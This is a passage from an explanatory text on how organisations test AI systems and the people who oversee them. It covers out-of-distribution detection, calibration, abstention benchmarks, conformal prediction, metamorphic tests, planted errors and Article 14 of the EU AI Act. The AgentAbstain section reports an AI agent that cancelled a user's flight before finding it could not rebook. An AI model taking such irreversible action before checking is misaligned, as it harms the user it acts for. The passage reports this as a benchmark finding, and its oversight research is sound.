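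A loss of skill also does not necessarily lead to more wrong results, because the AI may improve at the same time, as it did in the example of the doctor's threshold. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of errors that people miss rises from 16% to 50%. The share of wrong results then falls from 1.6% to 1.0%. The loss of skill would still matter whenever the AI is unavailable or is used on a kind of case on which it has not improved. If its error rate on unusual cases stayed at 10%, wrong results on those cases would rise from 1.6% to 5%.

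Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning beginners to learn a task with or without AI. Some months later, both groups would review the same AI outputs, some with planted errors, and the researchers would count both missed errors and needless objections. They would also have to measure how well each participant understood the task before the review, to see whether understanding explains any difference between the groups.

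It may be hard to keep a group learning without AI for that long. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it. In the second pilot, about a quarter still did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers had to switch recruitment platforms and check screen recordings to get a group that worked without AI for about an hour.

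## Tests and working practices that expose these failures

Organisations that already use AI can't wait for such an experiment before they choose safeguards. These safeguards can test the system or the people who review its output.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

*Out-of-distribution detection* is meant to identify inputs unlike the training data, so that a person can deal with them. Developers usually add a detector to a finished classifier. The detector scores inputs, and the developers choose a threshold that lets through most familiar ones, typically 95%. Some detectors treat an input as unfamiliar if the classifier gives no label a high probability. Others use *features*, the numbers the network computes just before it scores the labels, and measure how far they are from those of the training examples.

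*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers cannot tell from a classifier's uncertainty or its features whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat, although cats are familiar, and may be confident about an object it has never seen. Features are also unreliable for this purpose, because a network learns only those that help it tell its training labels apart. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUC of 0.54, hardly better than chance, because the network had never needed to learn how dogs differ from cats.

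Detectors do better when unfamiliar inputs look very different from familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 655 difficult pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. These pictures belong to none of the categories, but people had originally put them in one, such as a small freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray. With thresholds that let through 95% of familiar pictures, every combination of classifier and detector also let through at least 51% of these. The best combination with a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels let through 64.4%. On another recent set of unfamiliar pictures, the best detectors' rate was about a quarter as high.

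Suppose 20 of 1,000 pictures are unfamiliar and as difficult as these, and a detector misses 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones. It flags about 7 of the 20, along with 49 of the 980 familiar pictures, so a person checks about 56 pictures and about 13 unfamiliar ones still get through. A detector also cannot reveal a hidden constraint in an ordinary request, such as a question about washing a car, because nothing about the request is unusual.

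### Confidence after a shift

A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the outputs to which it gives 80%, for instance, 80% should be correct:

$$\Pr(\text{output is right}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p .$$

Developers often correct a classifier by *temperature scaling*, which means dividing all its scores by one constant before converting them into percentages. They choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out data. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested this correction on photographs distorted in 16 ways, each at five strengths. Calibration error stayed low for mild distortions but rose significantly for stronger ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked better. A hospital can recalibrate a model on its own records, as with the sepsis alarm, but it first needs to know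 which of its patients had the condition.

Language models can state how confident they are in their answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When guessing a person's age at death to within a year, they gave themselves a 34% chance of being right on average, while the true chance was about 10%. The study varied difficulty and did not test distribution shift, but overconfidence on hard questions means that a model's stated confidence is least reliable as a warning where an overseer most needs it.

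Some developers train a separate program to estimate a model's confidence. According to *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), this can improve calibration on the kind of question the program was trained on, but the gains do not consistently carry over to code and factual questions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a more robust method. When the calibration and test data were in different languages, the method's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the probabilities the model gave the words of its answer. Some confidence estimates can therefore remain useful under shift, but developers need to test each one on data that differ from its calibration data.

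### Abstention and a threshold for ten invoices

A system *abstains* when it declines to answer and leaves the case to a person. In the notation of *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), it answers if its confidence $c$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$. *Coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and *risk* is the error rate among those.

Suppose the invoice program reads ten domestic invoices and later ten foreign ones, with the same confidences each time (✓ marks a correct amount).

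| Confidence | 99% | 97% | 95% | 92% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Foreign | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |

| Threshold | Coverage | Risk, domestic | Risk, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% | 50% |
| 75% | 70% | 14% | 57% |
| 85% | 60% | 0% | 50% |

On domestic invoices, a confidence threshold of 85% sends four cases to a clerk, including all three that the program got wrong. On foreign invoices, it also sends four cases to the clerk, but the program is wrong on half of the rest, the same error rate as without a threshold. A firm that monitored only coverage, the share of invoices the program handles itself, would notice no change.

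The best threshold depends on costs. If an error costs $K_E$ and a referral to the clerk costs $K_A$, the program should answer when the expected cost of an error is no greater than the cost of a referral:

$$(1-p)\,K_E\le K_A\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ge 1-\frac{K_A}{K_E}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral, the threshold is 90%. This rule works only if $p$ is the true probability of being right, so it fails when $p$ is poorly calibrated.

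Language models can also abstain by saying that they don't know or that a question lacks information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models, all of them now old, on questions that included some with false premises or missing details. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it.

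Some newer models abstain very often, but not always when they should. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research. Each question came in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one with a wrong answer in its place. Both versions let the model abstain. When the correct answer was present, abstention rates ranged from 0% to 63% across the models. Replacing it with a wrong answer raised the rate by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra had the largest increase, from 63% to 74%.

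Abstaining on both versions is reasonable when a model lacks knowledge of the finding, so the small increase partly reflects how obscure the questions are. The researchers also relied on automatic checks to confirm that the wrong options were wrong. Still, the result shows why developers should not judge a model by how often it abstains.

An AI agent that should abstain from a task has to do so before it acts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. In one kind of failure, an agent cancelled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then told the user that it could not rebook. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Language models wrote the tasks, although human reviewers approved at least 94% of a sample. Developers have released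 stronger models since the study appeared in July.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

*Conformal prediction* adds a range to a prediction and guarantees how often the range will contain the true value. Suppose an engineer has a model that predicts the strength of concrete. The engineer tests it on 19 specimens kept out of training and finds that its largest error is 6 megapascals (MPa). For a new specimen with a predicted strength of 40 MPa, the engineer reports a range of 34 to 46 MPa.

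The guarantee requires the 20 specimens to be *exchangeable*, which means that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new specimen then has a probability of at most 1 in 20 of producing a larger error than all the others, so the range contains its true strength with a probability of at least 95%. In general, with $n$ test cases and an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, the engineer takes the $k$-th smallest error, where

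$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The model doesn't have to be accurate, since a poor one simply produces wide ranges.

If the 19 specimens were less than a month old and the new one has hardened for a year, they are no longer exchangeable. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, measured the effect on seven engineering datasets, including one on concrete. When the test cases came from the same source as the training data, the ranges from conformal methods contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on every dataset. Under the most severe shifts, such as older concrete or an engine fault absent from the training data, the ranges from the 11 methods that always gave one contained the true value, on average, between 40% and 75% of the time.

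A twelfth method, weighted conformal prediction, gives each test case a weight of $Q(x)/P(x)$, as in the formula for covariate shift. If too few test cases resemble the new one, it returns an infinite range, which in effect means it abstains. It did this for 85% of cases under the most severe shifts. Abstaining is sensible, but it leaves the engineer without a usable prediction. For the few older concrete specimens that received a finite range, the range contained the true strength only 67% of the time. The method also cannot detect concept shift, because the inputs may look familiar while their relation to the outcome has changed.

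### Changing an input in a way whose effect is known

A *metamorphic test* compares a system's outputs on two related inputs, so nobody needs to know the correct output for either. If someone rewrites an invoice with German number formatting, the amount due should stay the same. If someone doubles every item and charge, the amount should double. In symbols, the tester chooses a change $t$ to the input and the effect $r$ it should have on the output, and checks that

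$$f(t(x))=r(f(x)).$$

The Arctic questions and the paired car wash questions work in much the same way. A sepsis team could delete a blood culture order from a patient's record and see how much the score falls. A large fall would suggest that the model relies on the doctor's suspicion.

*Property-based testing* checks a condition that every correct output must satisfy, usually on many automatically generated inputs. The faulty page function from the chapter on code computed $f(n)=\lfloor n/10\rfloor+1$. With ten results per page and at least one result, a correct answer satisfies

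$$10\,(f(n)-1)<n\le 10\,f(n),$$

because the last page must contain something and all the results must fit. The faulty function breaks this rule at every multiple of ten. Three random inputs had a 73% chance of missing the fault, but 100 random inputs have a chance of only $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%.

A reasonable metamorphic test can miss a fault. Ten more results should add one page, so a test could check that $f(n+10)=f(n)+1$, but the faulty function passes it for every $n$. A violation proves that at least one output is wrong, but two wrong outputs can still satisfy the rule. Someone also has to think of the rule, which is difficult when the constraint is hidden. Random changes are also a weak test against an attacker. The Go researchers had to train an adversary to find KataGo's weakness, and adversarial training stopped only the attacks it included.

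### Results by group and checks after release

An average hides rare failures, so developers should also report results for each important group of cases. A 95% coverage guarantee allows every miss to fall in the same 5% of cases. Lawal and colleagues found that even under a moderate shift, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 percentage points below the average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting a model abstain can raise average accuracy while widening the gap between groups, especially when the model relies on shortcut features. A shortcut can give a model high confidence in wrong answers about one group, and a confidence threshold will not remove those errors.

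When people use an AI system for advice, developers should also report how well those people perform with it. The researchers who tested nurses with misleading predictions describe a method for this, Joint Activity Testing, in AI Frontiers. It measures how people and AI perform together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and keeps the results for each kind of case separate. The researchers acknowledge that it is slower and more expensive than testing the AI alone. Reporting results by group also depends on defining the right groups, and results for small groups are imprecise.

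After release, a firm can have someone check a random sample of outputs. Suppose a clerk checks 100 invoices a week and raises the alarm at five or more errors. If the error rate stays at 1%, the clerk will raise a false alarm in about 0.3% of weeks. If the rate rises to 8.8%, as in the example with foreign suppliers, the clerk will raise the alarm in about 95% of weeks. The same sample would rarely include a situation that occurs once in 2,000 cases, so the firm also needs to check unusual cases deliberately.

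Monitoring inputs or the number of alerts is faster than checking outputs, because nobody has to establish the correct answers. But it cannot show how many alerts are wrong, as was the case with the sepsis alarm in 2020. Both methods detect a problem only after it occurs in use, and checking outputs also requires a person who can recognise the errors.

### Recording a judgement first

An AI's answer cannot influence a judgment that the overseer makes before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend having people record their view first, which also gives others a record to examine later. However, they report no trial of their own and note early evidence that users tend to dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

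In two medical studies already described, the dermatology physicians and the pathologists judged each case before seeing the AI's answer, yet some still gave up correct judgements for wrong advice. Neither study compared this order with showing the AI's answer first, so their results cannot establish whether judging first helps.

The method lets a hospital count how often the AI changes a judgement for better or worse. Using it on every case would lose much of the time the AI saves, but a random sample would be enough to estimate both rates.

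### Planting errors to measure detection

Airport security tests overseers more directly. Software inserts pictures of weapons or explosives into X-ray images of real bags, records whether the screener reports them, and then reveals that they were not real. An organisation can also plant known errors in AI output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training.

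Suppose an overseer catches 28 of 40 planted errors, a rate $H$ of 70% (95% confidence interval roughly 55% to 82%). If the overseer also found $k=35$ real errors in the same period, the number of real errors that got through is about

$$k\,\frac{1-H}{H}=35\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=15 .$$

This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If real errors are subtler and the overseer caught only 35% of them, 65 errors got through. The organisation should base planted errors on real ones that reviewers have missed. It should also count needless objections, since an overseer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

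Planting errors also changes the overseer's work. In the earlier signal detection example, a doctor with the best threshold caught only about 12% of errors when 2% of the advice was wrong. If planted errors raise that share to 10%, and the doctor treats them like real ones, the best threshold falls. The doctor catches 69% of errors but wrongly objects to 31% of correct advice, up from about 1%. The measured catch rate therefore applies only while the organisation keeps planting errors at the same rate.

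Trials appear to offer little evidence on whether regularly planting errors improves people's oversight of AI over time. Most of the experiments with doctors used planted errors to measure performance on a single occasion. If an overseer accepts a planted error, the organisation has to remove it before it can affect a patient or a payment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use data from planted errors to judge employees, who might then concentrate on passing the test.

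### Regular practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, or alternate between assisted and unassisted work. This is plausible because the programmers who learned Trio without AI encountered more errors and did better on the quiz questions about finding errors. But that experiment tested learning, so it does not show how much practice an expert needs to maintain a skill.

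The colonoscopy studies provide little support for any particular schedule of unaided practice. The Polish centres were already alternating between days with and without AI when their unaided detection rate fell. The Norwegian doctors used AI for longer, and their rate did not fall significantly afterwards. Neither study compared different amounts of practice. Until a study does, the stronger reason for unaided sessions is that they can reveal a decline in skill, if the organisation scores them against known answers and uses cases of similar difficulty each time.

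### Explanations that only increase agreement

An explanation may help an overseer find errors, or it may only make the overseer more willing to accept the AI's advice. In signal detection terms, better error detection is a rise in $d'$, the ability to tell wrong advice from right, while greater willingness to accept is a rise in $c$, the threshold for objecting. If $d'$ stays at 1 and $c$ rises from 1 to 1.5, the overseer objects to 7% of right advice instead of 16%, but catches only 31% of wrong advice instead of 50%. The overseer now agrees with the AI more often, so a hospital that measured only agreement would see an improvement.

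In the nurse study, some participants saw the AI's prediction of how likely a patient was to need emergency attention, and others also saw annotations highlighting relevant data from the patient's record. Adding the annotations made no significant difference, according to AI Frontiers. The annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Explanations are more likely to help when the overseer can check them quickly, such as when they give the page where a penicillin allergy is recorded.

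### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

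These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most high-risk systems. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and the later covers AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

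The nurse study criticizes Article 14 for calling for oversight without examining how AI changes people's decisions. An overseer can know about automation bias and still be unable to tell which advice is wrong. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, but a company could use planted errors to show that its oversight works.

### Matching remedies to failures

The table lists what each remedy can reveal and what it is likely to miss. It includes a trained attacker because none of the other remedies searches for adversarial inputs.

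| Remedy | Can reveal | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Distribution shift and edge cases that look different | Unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones, hidden constraints |
| Confidence threshold | Errors about which the system is unsure | Confident errors, especially after a shift |
| Conformal prediction | Predictions too uncertain to use | Concept shift, failures concentrated in a small group |
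| Metamorphic and property-based tests | Shortcut features, edge cases, constraints that someone has identified | Consistent errors, constraints nobody has thought of |
| Trained attacker | Adversarial inputs | Attacks that its search does not find |
| Results by group and scenario | Edge cases and shifts that an average hides | Groups that nobody defined |
| Monitoring after release | Distribution shift in use | Very rare failures, errors that the checker also accepts |
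| Judgement recorded first | Automation bias | Errors the person would have made alone |
| Planted errors | False acceptance | Real errors that are subtler than the planted ones |
| Scored practice without AI | Deskilling | Lapses of attention while supervising AI |
| Explanations | Errors that the overseer can quickly check | Errors with a persuasive explanation |
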